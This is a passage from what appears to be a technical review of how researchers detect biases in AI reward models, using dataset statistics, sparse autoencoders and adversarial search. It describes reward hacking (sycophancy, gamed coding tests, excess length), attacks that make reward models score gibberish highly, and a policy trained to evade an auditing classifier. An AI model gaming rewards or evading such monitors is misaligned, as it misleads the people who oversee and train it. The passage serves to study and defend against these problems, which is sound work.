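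The two classifiers responded differently to the removal of one pattern, which combines a word such as "there" or "is" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis and has an odds ratio of 5.39. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 6.8 points but had practically no effect on RoBERTa over 78 edited examples. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the dataset alone, because both classifiers learned from the same correlations.

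The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, combines "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It failed the last step for both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a classifier depends on the pattern. But the pattern is rare, and the test had only 27 usable edited examples, compared with 421 for negation words. The average fall was 7.4 points, almost the same as for negation words. The classifiers may well depend on this pattern too, and a larger sample could have shown it. Searches for unanticipated biases will often face this problem, since many such biases are probably rare.

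They also tried two datasets of film reviews, where the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The procedure found ten patterns in each, all of them lists of words or phrases such as "superb" and "terrible", with average odds ratios near 5. Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and BERT didn't depend on any of those. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment being classified and so aren't shortcuts.

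Their results on toxic comments don't fit that explanation. The pattern with the largest effect was insults, such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points, but insults are surely part of what makes a comment toxic. The film reviews may have given a different result because an edit that keeps a review positive has to replace "superb" with some other praise. On the toxic comments, the procedure still did better than a simpler count of single words, which produced only insults. Six of its ten patterns concern religious, racial or sexual identity, and they cover six of the eight groups that the dataset's makers had annotated, though GPT-4o never saw the annotations.

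The last step therefore shows whether a classifier uses a pattern. To determine whether the classifier should use it, the procedure relies only on GPT-4o's first guess. In the notation for counterfactual pairs, the procedure measures something like R(A) but has no equivalent of J(A), the judge's verdict on whether the attribute makes an answer better.

### Correlations in a reward model benchmark

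Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first four steps on RewardBench 2, treating "chosen" and "rejected" as the labels. They did not test a reward model. Their findings describe the benchmark's answers, and each of its six subsets gave different ones:

| Subset | Pattern in the answer | Associated label | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
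| Safety | Refusal phrase, after a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Maths | An offer to help solve the problem step by step | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |
| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates passed | – | – |

Ravuru and Srivastava overstate their findings when they describe these as known reward model biases that the procedure recovered. In the Focus subset, long answers with bullet points are mostly the worse ones, so a reward model that overrates length would do badly there. The ratio of 161, which they attribute to apologetic refusals, is for refusals of prompts about personal information, where refusing is often the right response. The ratio is also so large partly because every answer with this pattern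 was chosen, and an odds ratio becomes very large when one cell of the table is almost empty. In the Ties subset, the names of the Hogwarts houses passed the statistical tests with a ratio of 3.60, which Ravuru and Srivastava themselves attribute to noise from one topic.

The correlations are still a useful warning about the benchmark. A debiasing method that marked down every long answer would tend to gain accuracy on the Focus subset without judging the content any better. By making a count like this before the experiment, researchers could identify the subsets that can't be used to tell a real correction from an overcorrection.

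### How a sparse autoencoder produces candidates

GPT-4o still has to think of every pattern in this procedure. A sparse autoencoder can produce candidates without that step. It is a small network that takes a vector h, such as the activations in one layer of a language model, and rewrites it as a combination of features. In the version that several of these studies use, the encoder computes

z = TopK( W_enc (h − b) )

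where TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then tries to restore the original vector:

ĥ = W_dec z + b

Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ. Since only a few entries of z can be active at once, the network must learn features that are each useful for some inputs and irrelevant to most others. Many respond to something recognisable, such as code or apologies.

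To turn a feature into a candidate bias, researchers still have to connect it with the reward or the preference labels and describe it in words. They usually get the description by showing a language model the texts that activate the feature most.

### Features of preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, apply this method to the comparisons that reward models learn from. A text embedding model turns each answer in a pair into a vector. The autoencoder takes the difference between the two vectors as input, so its features describe how two answers to the same prompt differ. The autoencoder learns 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes the difference. A second language model then applies that description to 300 new pairs, and the team discards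 the feature if the results don't correlate with the feature's actual values.

A logistic regression connects each remaining feature z with the annotators' choices:

P(first answer preferred) = σ( α + β·z + γ·ℓ )

Here ℓ is the difference in word count. Including it prevents a feature from looking important only because it tends to come with longer answers. The team uses the fitted formula to calculate how many points the win rate changes when an answer has the feature.

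The search was unrestricted apart from this control for length, and the results differ widely among the seven datasets. In the votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowers the win rate by 31 points and Markdown formatting raises it by 19. Informal language raises the win rate on Reddit but lowers it in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested values. In Community Alignment, another dataset about values, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowers the win rate by 34 points.

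That last result is a good example of an unanticipated bias. Three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely cause. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. A reward model trained on such data could learn to give lower scores to responses that discuss sustainability, even when it is relevant. To test this, someone would have to train a reward model on the data and score counterfactual pairs on prompts about topics such as the environmental impact of flying.

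For refusals, the team did train reward models. In many LMArena pairs, one answer refuses a harmful request, the other complies, and voters chose the one that complies. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the right answer in only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. When the team reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature and trained on the result, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere. The pairs identified using the feature had therefore shaped the reward model's behaviour. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it concerns a whole group of examples and doesn't separate the effect of refusal from that of the harmful content in the other answer.

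Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure their features influenced the annotators, but add that a model can learn a feature whether or not it did. On average, the features capture only 67% of the improvement over guessing that a fine-tuned reward model achieves on the same choices. The team excluded maths and programming questions because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. With only 32 features per dataset, a rare quirk is unlikely to get its own feature.

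### Features inside a reward model

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post from July 2024, is an early attempt to look inside a trained model. It describes training autoencoders on a 7-billion-parameter preference model, finding the features that raised or lowered the reward most, and using them to write a "jailbreak" answer by hand.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the autoencoder into the reward model. Their model, SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama 3 language model, passes the activations at the last token through an autoencoder, and computes the reward as a weighted sum:

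r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer activates three features: technical content (z = 2.0, w = 0.5), a closing offer of help (z = 1.0, w = 0.3) and an insult (z = 0.5, w = −0.8). The reward is 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.9, of which the closing offer contributes 0.3. Real sums are far longer, since the autoencoder for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 65,536 features, and up to 192 can be active at once.

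The largest SARM scores 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 71.8 of a conventional Skywork model, so the readable sum doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. GPT-4o labelled the features without a list of expected biases. In the published examples, a feature for calculations and programming and one for ethical considerations have positive weights, while features for offensive language and harmful advice have negative weights. These are sensible preferences, and Zhang and colleagues report no unexpected bias. In their one intervention, they chose a feature because it was linked to safety and changed its weight, which raised the scores of safe answers and hardly affected the others.

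Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct the reward without access to the original reward model. They collect answers from a policy before and after training, and train a new network to pick out the one post-training answer from a group that also contains four pre-training answers. The network's score serves as the reconstructed reward, and its ranking of answers correlates with that of the original reward models at 0.81 to 0.89. Because the reconstruction is based on changes in the policy, it should mostly reflect biases that the policy has exploited.

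An autoencoder then splits the reconstructed reward into a weighted sum. To find the suspicious features, the team uses answers already known to exploit the reward and computes for each feature

H = (mean contribution on known exploits − mean contribution overall) / standard deviation

A feature counts as suspicious if H exceeds 2 and the feature raises the reward on the known exploits. These criteria flagged 22 features in an experiment on excessive length, including padding, restatement, needless caveats and long lists, and 19 in one on excessive caution. Beigi and colleagues supplied examples of each problem, so their claim that the method finds these patterns without being told what to look for is true only of the details. They concede in their limitations section that needing 100 to 500 such examples restricts the method's use on unanticipated exploits.

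*SteerRM* also starts from a named bias. The team generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text, and selected the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the difference. Setting these features to zero produced the gain on hard comparisons mentioned earlier, but it lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 points on easy ones, where the better answer also has the better formatting. The same method worked for politeness. Adding polite phrases to the worse answers lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and the intervention raised it to 66.0%.

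The fifth study, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), looks for features that change when a small edit reverses a reward model's preference. It uses three preset edits: paraphrases of the words that affect the score most, added phrases such as a statement that the answer is safe, and a secret trigger word in a deliberately poisoned model. For one Skywork model, a classifier distinguished paraphrased pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy when it used autoencoder features, compared with 50.9% when it used the raw activations.

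Repairing the preferences was much harder than detecting the changes. Suppressing the features that the paraphrases activated most restored the correct preference in only 29.5% of cases, and a learned correction did so in 20.5%. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. A feature can reliably indicate a paraphrase without causing the reversed preference, so correlation does not establish dependence inside a reward model either.

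| Work | What the autoencoder splits up | Link to the reward | Choice of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | Differences between the embeddings of two answers | Regression on preference labels | Free, with length held constant |
| Zhang and colleagues | Activations halfway through a language model | Weights in the reward formula | Free, except for the safety intervention |
| Beigi and colleagues | Activations of a reconstructed reward model | Weights in the reward formula | Known exploits of two kinds |
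| *SteerRM* | Activations in the early layers of existing reward models | Change in accuracy after suppression | Markdown or politeness pairs |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Activations in layer 12 of existing reward models | Change in preference after suppression or correction | Three preset changes |

Researchers have found unexpected preferences in data with autoencoders, but most work on reward models uses them to locate a problem that someone had already named. Wang and colleagues, who found the triple spaces by searching in words, report little success with autoencoder features but still consider the approach viable.

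### What the measurements miss

A line of Python can count words, but it can't recognise a plausible-sounding false detail, the feature behind the strongest bias in the Skywork model. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their procedure misses everything that depends on meaning. When it found nothing in the instruction-following subset, they couldn't tell whether the subset had no shortcut or had one that code couldn't express.

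One reply is to let a language model do the counting. When Movva and colleagues compare datasets, they have a language model mark which of two answers has more of a feature. This extends the method to tone and content but makes the counts less certain. Ravuru and Srivastava compared Qwen3-32B's judgments with those of exact code, and the two agreed 93.9% of the time on simple patterns but only 84.8% of the time on patterns that combined several conditions. Features based on meaning have no exact code to compare with, so the language model's error rate on them is harder to know.

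Autoencoder features also need a language model to name them, and the names can be misleading. One of the features that *SteerRM* suppresses responds to the double asterisks that mark bold type in Markdown. GPT-4o-mini described it as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", with no mention of asterisks. A rewriter given this description would produce the wrong test pairs. In SARM, one of the three texts printed for the "ethical considerations" feature is an offer to answer further questions. If the feature regularly responds to such closing phrases, its positive weight could reflect a bias toward them that the name hides.

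Checks like the one on 300 new pairs catch some of these mistakes, and so does reading the examples, as with sustainability. Developers who only want to suppress a feature don't need to name it. But a fresh test set needs a description that a rewriter can follow, and each description has to pass the same test on counterfactual pairs as one that a language model proposed from scores.

The autoencoder also loses information. *SteerRM* uses autoencoders trained on the original Llama model, which reproduce a reward model's activations well only in the first ten layers. Fine-tuning changed the later layers more, so covering them would require training a new autoencoder for each reward model. Even in the first ten layers, replacing the activations with their reconstruction, without suppressing any features, shifted the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, which is at least as large as many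 biases.

Finally, all of these measurements start from existing answers. None of the sampled answers contained the triple spaces, so neither a count nor an autoencoder could have found them. But a policy in training can write answers unlike any in the dataset.

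## The view that only adversarial search finds the errors that training will exploit

Policy training is a search for high scores, so supporters of adversarial search argue that developers should deliberately run the same kind of search before training. Such a search needs no hypothesis about what the reward model overrates, and it can find errors that nobody could describe.

It is fairly easy to show that adversarial search finds errors, but harder to show that a policy would learn the same ones, because the search and training usually optimise different things.

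### Searching for disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to write bad responses that a reward model scores highly. Their method, Adv-RM, needs an automatic sign that a response is bad, since asking people about every attempt would cost too much. It uses a low score from a second reward model. The attacking policy tries to maximise

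average of [ R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y) ], subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second reward model's score, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. T(x) is the target's average score for an ordinary model's responses to the prompt x, so the target must score the response above that average. λ determines how much a low score from the second model counts. The team tried values of 8, 10 and 12.

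λ is large so that the attacker is rewarded mainly for responses that the second model scores low. Suppose response P gets 3 from the target and 1 from the second model, while response Q gets 0.5 and −1.5. The gap is 2 points both times, but both models give P a positive score. With λ = 10, the attacker's reward is 3 − 10 = −7 for P and 0.5 + 15 = 15.5 for Q, so it learns to write responses like Q. When the team gave the two models equal weight, the success rate in one test fell from 92.9% to 16.4%. Without the threshold T(x), it fell to zero.

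Disagreement between reward models can be a sign of a low-quality response. Two models trained on similar comparisons will score familiar kinds of response similarly, but their scores can diverge on unusual responses, which the data doesn't constrain and which are often bad. Bukharin and colleagues checked this in a synthetic setting, with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary responses, too weak to indicate quality, and −0.70 on the attacker's responses.

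In the synthetic setting, the attack succeeded on all 128 test prompts, even under a strict standard that required a gold score far below average. The team then attacked three leading reward models. Four people, who didn't know which method had produced each response, compared the results with ordinary responses. The table shows how often people preferred one response while the target scored the other higher.

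| Target | Adv-RM | Ordinary policy, trained too long | Synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The errors differed between reward models. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly to the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. A test set made of such responses may therefore be of little use for reward models other than the one attacked.

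LLM judges sometimes confirmed fewer of the errors than people did. For Llama-Nemotron, Llama 405B rated the attack as the worse response in 24% of cases, compared with 83% for people. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that these responses can fool LLM judges too. If so, a search that relies on an LLM judge to recognise bad responses would miss some of them.

### Errors that both reward models share

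If both reward models overrate a response, R₂ is high and the attacker is not rewarded for writing it. Bukharin and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it is a serious one because length bias and sycophancy come from human preferences that many reward models learn from.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares Adv-RM with its own method. This method trains a policy, the Hacker, to earn high rewards while avoiding detection by a classifier, the Auditor, which uses the reward model's activations to estimate whether a response is genuine. Training also penalizes the Hacker for drifting from its starting model. The table shows the results for policies built on Llama-3.1-8B.

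| | Sycophantic answers | Average length (tokens) | Gamed coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary training | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor lowers suspicious rewards during training | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that both of its reward models learned from the same data. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Most of the difference between Adv-RM and their full method comes from having the Auditor active during training. When both methods only supply examples for retraining, the Hacker's examples do 4 or 5 percentage points better on sycophancy and coding. Adv-RM still prevents more than half of the rise in sycophancy,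 so its search helps with at least one shared bias.

The second reward model can also be wrong when the target is right. Adv-RM then treats a good response as an error, which may explain some of the attacks on the Nemotron models that people did not confirm.

### Does fixing these errors help the policy?

Bukharin and colleagues turned the attacker's responses into training data. In each new pair, the preferred response was an ordinary one with an above-average score, and the rejected response was the attacker's. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, trained a reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Using many more pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacker's responses are not very diverse. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary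 RLHF.

Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. In the synthetic setting, the best gold score rose only a little, so the main benefit was a later decline. These results are good evidence that some of the errors matter, since fixing errors that no policy would reach should not change how policies train. But another method, which compares a prompt's responses with random responses to other prompts, was also competitive. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training the reward model on more kinds of bad text, however one obtains them.

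The table of attacks on the three leading models contains evidence against this view. Its "ordinary policy" was trained for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, which should have given it time to exploit the reward model, yet it produced far fewer errors than the attacker. In the synthetic setting, Bukharin and colleagues found that such a policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. If training mostly leads to excessive formatting, a search that finds missing punctuation has found a different error from the one training exploits.

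Adv-RM's objective makes this likely. Suppose that deleting punctuation lowers the target's score by 0.3 and the second model's score by 2. With λ = 10, the attacker gains −0.3 + 20 = 19.7 points, so it learns to leave punctuation out. A policy trained on the target alone would lose 0.3 points by doing the same. In this example, the target penalises missing punctuation, but too lightly. Some of the errors Adv-RM finds may be of this kind, and training on the target would not reward a policy for exploiting them.

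### Steering a response one token at a time

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for failures in text closer to ordinary writing and don't need a second reward model. They look for versions of the better answer that score below the original worse one, and versions of the worse answer that score above the original better one.

To find an overrated bad answer, they first train a language model on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write the kind of answer that people rejected. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the program takes its five most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

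r(x, answer so far + token) + α·log π(token | x, answer so far)

The first term is the reward for the unfinished answer. The second favours tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, which keeps the text readable, and α sets the balance between the two terms. To find good answers that are scored too low, the program uses a normally trained model and steers it towards low rewards instead. Reward models learn from complete answers, so their scores for unfinished ones are only a rough guide.

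Pathmanathan and Huang compared their search with random edits and with a language model that changes answers along preset attributes. They used a reward model built on Mistral 7B and two datasets about harmful requests and helpfulness, Anthropic's HH (42,537 training pairs) and PKU BeaverTails (about 75,000). On 512 test pairs per dataset, their search was better than both alternatives at producing good answers that the reward model underrated. For bad answers that it overrated, the simpler methods did about as well. The search found more failures when it considered ten tokens at each step instead of five, but the text became harder to read.

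They also generated failures from the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranked most confidently, and adding these enlarged the training data by about 10%. The retrained reward model performed better on average on responses with padding, odd capitalization, repetition and misspellings. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails.

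### High scores for gibberish

A search that isn't restricted to readable language finds much larger errors. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to find meaningless text that scores highly, with the reward model's scores as the only feedback. The main target was Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model in which Wang and colleagues found the preference for triple spaces. It gave GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts a mean score of 17.5. Two versions of the search produced gibberish with mean scores of 33.6 and 43.8, and all 800 responses from the second version scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. A related reward model built on Qwen3-8B had the same weakness.

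Random gibberish scored −3.4 on average and never outscored GPT-5, so the reward model does not simply overrate unfamiliar text. The high scores depend on length and on particular patterns that only optimisation found. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the responses from one version of the search, the mean score stayed below GPT-5's until almost the full text was present. The mean rose from about 7 at seven-eighths of the maximum length to more than 30 at full length.

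High accuracy on a benchmark therefore doesn't show that a reward model will score this kind of text correctly. But most policy training penalizes moving away from ordinary language and the search did not, so the search doesn't show whether a policy would ever write such text.

### From examples to a bias

Wang and colleagues object that adversarial examples do not easily translate into general descriptions of a bias. Pathmanathan and Huang concede that their search finds failures but not the reasons for them. One of their examples shows how hard it can be to infer the reason for a failure.

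The prompt asks for help with a crime, and both original answers comply, with rewards of 3.28 and 2.08. The search produced a refusal with erratic capital letters, which scored −1.21. Pathmanathan and Huang label it a case of capitalised harmful words. But the reward model may have penalised the refusal itself, since the people who compared the original answers had only compliant ones to choose from. Sloppy text also doesn't always lower this model's scores. In another example, a misspelt answer that complies with a harmful request scored 6.03, well above both originals.

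Getting from such examples to a bias takes four steps:

1. **Cluster the examples.** A language model groups several hundred finds by what they have in common. Wang and colleagues found that a language model groups proposed attributes more accurately than text embeddings do. Whole responses are harder to group than short descriptions, so it may help to describe each find first.
2. **Describe each cluster.** A language model reads the finds beside ordinary responses to the same prompts and names the difference. The ordinary responses matter. Wang and colleagues planted artificial biases in a reward model, such as one for openings like "Sure", and their language model proposed the right attribute most often when some of the samples had it and others didn't.
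3. **Build counterfactual pairs.** A rewriter adds the described feature to ordinary responses, which gives R(A) and J(A).
4. **Confirm on new prompts.** The measurement should hold for prompts that played no part in the search and for more than one rewriter.

The third step can show that the description is wrong. For the refusal, a rewriter could add erratic capitals to a normal refusal and, separately, correct the capitals in the one that the search found. If neither edit changes the reward much, the capitals were not the cause. For missing punctuation, R(A) could be negative, as in the example with the invented scores. Neither Bukharin and colleagues nor Pathmanathan and Huang applied all four steps to their finds, so nobody knows how many of them are biases in this sense.

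A supporter of adversarial search can reply that some errors have no short description, and that leaving them out would make a test look easier than it should. The gibberish supports this reply because no short fragment of it earns the high score, so a rewriter has no feature to add to an ordinary answer. A test can still include such errors by pairing each complete adversarial response with a normal one, but a debiased reward model might pass only because the attack was fitted to the old version. It is safer to run the search again on the debiased model and compare the success rates, which requires no description of the errors.

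### Which biases a policy amplifies

Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may never write the text that a reward model misjudges. The frequency of such text varied widely in their own samples. On the relevant topics, 33.1% of ordinary answers praised a conspiracy believer's vigilance, 2.0% included a "What would change my view" sentence, and none had triple spaces.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much such frequencies matter. When training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(k·r) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reward, and k measures how strongly training optimises it. For an attribute A that appears in a share p of the starting model's responses to a prompt,

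change in frequency = p(1 − p)·(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(k·r) over responses with A, m₀ is the average over responses without it, and Z is the average over all responses. When k is small, this is approximately

change in frequency ≈ k·p(1 − p)·D(A)

where D(A) is the mean reward of responses with A minus the mean reward of responses without it. A policy amplifies an attribute when D(A) is positive, and by more when the attribute is neither very rare nor nearly universal.

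They also analyse best-of-N selection, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The chosen response can show the attribute only if at least one of the N does, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table applies these formulas to an invented bias that adds one point to the reward, with all else equal.

| Frequency at the start | After weak training (k = 1) | After strong training (k = 10) | Upper limit for best of 16 |
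|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 57% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 5.3% | 99.8% | 27.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 69% | 0.16% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A bias that is rare is unlikely to cause much trouble under weak optimisation or best-of-N selection, but rarity protects much less against strong optimisation. The last column also shows that a best-of-N experiment can't rule out trouble from a rare bias. Real training exploits biases less thoroughly than the ideal policy in the formula, since it can reinforce only responses that the policy being trained happens to write.

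The same formula suggests why a policy is unlikely to write the gibberish. The gibberish's mean score was at most about 26 points above that of GPT-5's answers, which would multiply its probability by e^(26k). But suppose it has about 2,000 tokens, each 150 times (roughly e^5 times) less likely than a token in an ordinary answer. The whole text is then e^10,000 times less likely, and k would have to be about 380 to make up for that.

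Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction on sycophancy. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and compared the mean rewards. Agreement scored higher on 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then ran best-of-N selection on responses from another model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A measurement of the reward model alone had predicted how selection would change the outputs, though only for a bias that was already well known.

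*Alignment Tampering* (2026) gives a second result for best-of-N, using reward models trained on responses in which a deliberate bias went along with slightly better quality. The share of biased responses rose from 11.0% to 33.2% as N increased from 1 to 16, well below the upper limit of about 85%. When biased and unbiased responses were about equally good, the share did not rise. A small difference in quality was enough to teach the reward model a strong association between the bias and being chosen. When biased responses were slightly better, only the chosen response was biased in 22.56% of the preference pairs, and only the rejected one was biased in 0.66%.

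D(A) and R(A) can differ because R(A) comes from edits that change only one attribute, while D(A) compares responses as the policy writes them, including everything that tends to accompany the attribute. For example, a closing offer of help might raise the reward by 0.5 in edited pairs, yet appear mostly in weak answers that score 1 point lower for other reasons. D(A) would then be −0.5, and training would at first make the offer rarer despite the bias. Wang and colleagues considered a definition of bias based on D(A) but rejected it because some attributes are too rare to sample.

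OpenAI used a comparison like D(A) to find the source of the goblins. Its researchers compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. The reward for the "Nerdy" personality favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. Training had amplified a bias nobody had anticipated, but the researchers made the comparison only after the habit had appeared.

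A confirmed flaw can also go almost unexploited in training. *HERALD* (2026) describes an audit that used edited pairs to find flaws in a reward before it was used to train agents that search for information and cite sources. In the training runs that followed, only 18 of 58,368 attempts (0.03%) triggered the detector for the confirmed flaw. That reward was a program with explicit rules, so the figure may not carry over to learned reward models.

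### Weighting a test by what the policy writes

The formula for weak optimisation suggests a weight for each bias in a test:

w(A) = p(1 − p)·D(A), or zero if D(A) is negative

To estimate p and D(A), researchers would sample responses from the policy on its training prompts, have a language model mark which show the attribute, and compare the rewards. If too few responses show the attribute, R(A) can replace D(A).

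At the frequencies Wang and colleagues measured, p(1 − p) is 0.331 × 0.669 = 0.221 for praise for vigilance and 0.020 × 0.980 = 0.0196 for the "What would change my view" sentence. If D(A) were the same for both, the first bias would get about 11 times as much weight as the second. A debiasing method that removed 80% of the first and 10% of the second would then score 45% on a plain average and 74% on the weighted one.

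The weights also have a serious weakness, because triple spaces and any other bias that the sample misses would get a weight of zero. Strong training can make a rare behaviour common. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, the policy gamed 3.8% of coding tests at the start and 56.9% after ordinary training, a larger rise than for sycophancy, which started at 34.1%. Weights based on the starting frequencies would have wrongly ranked sycophancy as the bigger problem unless D(A) was much larger for gaming.

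One remedy is to train a pilot policy against the original reward model and measure how often each attribute appears at several points during training. An attribute that becomes more common should get a higher weight, even if it was rare at first. Biases that never appear can have a separate, unweighted score, so that they stay in the result without dominating it.

Even a pilot run covers only its own prompts and its own stage of training. When Beigi and colleagues trained the Hacker only on coding, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Mentions of goblins also spread. The reward applied only to the "Nerdy" personality, but as mentions rose under that personality, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's outputs then became training data for later models, which could make the words more common before the next round of reinforcement learning began.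 Frequencies measured in one generation of a model may therefore underestimate those in the next.

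## Training on a discovered bias or keeping it for the test

Once a search has found a bias, developers can write training pairs that teach the reward model to ignore it, or they can keep it out of training and check later whether a debiasing method has weakened it. They can't use the same bias for both. If a reward model has trained on hundreds of padded answers, testing it on new padded answers shows only whether the training worked for padding, and no longer gives evidence about biases that nobody has found yet.

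The argument for training on a discovered bias is that the reward model will keep passing it on to policies until someone fixes it. Developers can also run the search again when they need test material. Some discovered biases would make poor general tests anyway, because they hardly transfer to other reward models.

The case for keeping discovered biases for testing is that a careful search confirms few of them, and training on them quickly uses up the supply. Developers who train on every bias they find also can't tell whether a method makes reward models more reliable in general or removes only those biases.

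Some of the discovered biases could be used for training and the rest kept for the test, but near-duplicates make them hard to divide. The 14 biases that Lai and colleagues found in the judge Qwen3-8B include "educational value bias" and "educational bias", as well as "information bias" and "actionable information bias". A random division could put one bias from such a pair in training and the other in the test. Someone has to decide which biases are related so that they can be kept on the same side.

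The choice depends mostly on whether training on some biases also weakens others. If it does, developers lose little by training on most of what they find. Otherwise, good results on the biases used in training are misleading, and a test on other biases is much more valuable.

### A repair built from six biases

*RewardExplainer* used the six biases it found for training: padding, polished language, restated details, broader scope, assertive wording and precise-looking uncertainty. For each bias, it took 500 pairs from a public preference dataset and had GPT-4o add the bias to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. For example, if the rejected answer says a model's accuracy should be around 70%, padding adds a second sentence that repeats the figure in other words.

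A separate call to GPT-4o then checked that the chosen answer was still better and that only the rejected one showed the bias. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 pairs passed this check and met a length limit, about a quarter of the 3,000 that six biases would give. The team trained the reward model on these pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. As a control, it trained another copy on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary.

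The table shows the percentage of pairs that each version ranked correctly. The first two benchmarks test for biases and similar faults, and JudgeBench tests general ability.

| Reward model | Extra training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX | Half with added biases | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
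| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Half with added biases | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | Half with added biases | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The control is the best part of this experiment because it shows that ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the gain on RewardHackBench. With only a before-and-after comparison, readers would have credited that share to the six biases. On JudgeBiasBench, the added biases account for most of the gain in FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B. For the Skywork model, adding the biases improved on ordinary pairs by only four test pairs out of 967 on RewardHackBench, too few to be meaningful.

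It is unclear whether all three repairs used the same six biases. According to the main text, the biases came from RM-Mistral-7B, but an appendix describes a separate search for each reward model. If all three repairs used the same six, the gains in FsfairX would be evidence that biases found in one reward model can help repair another.

### How far the benchmarks overlap with the training

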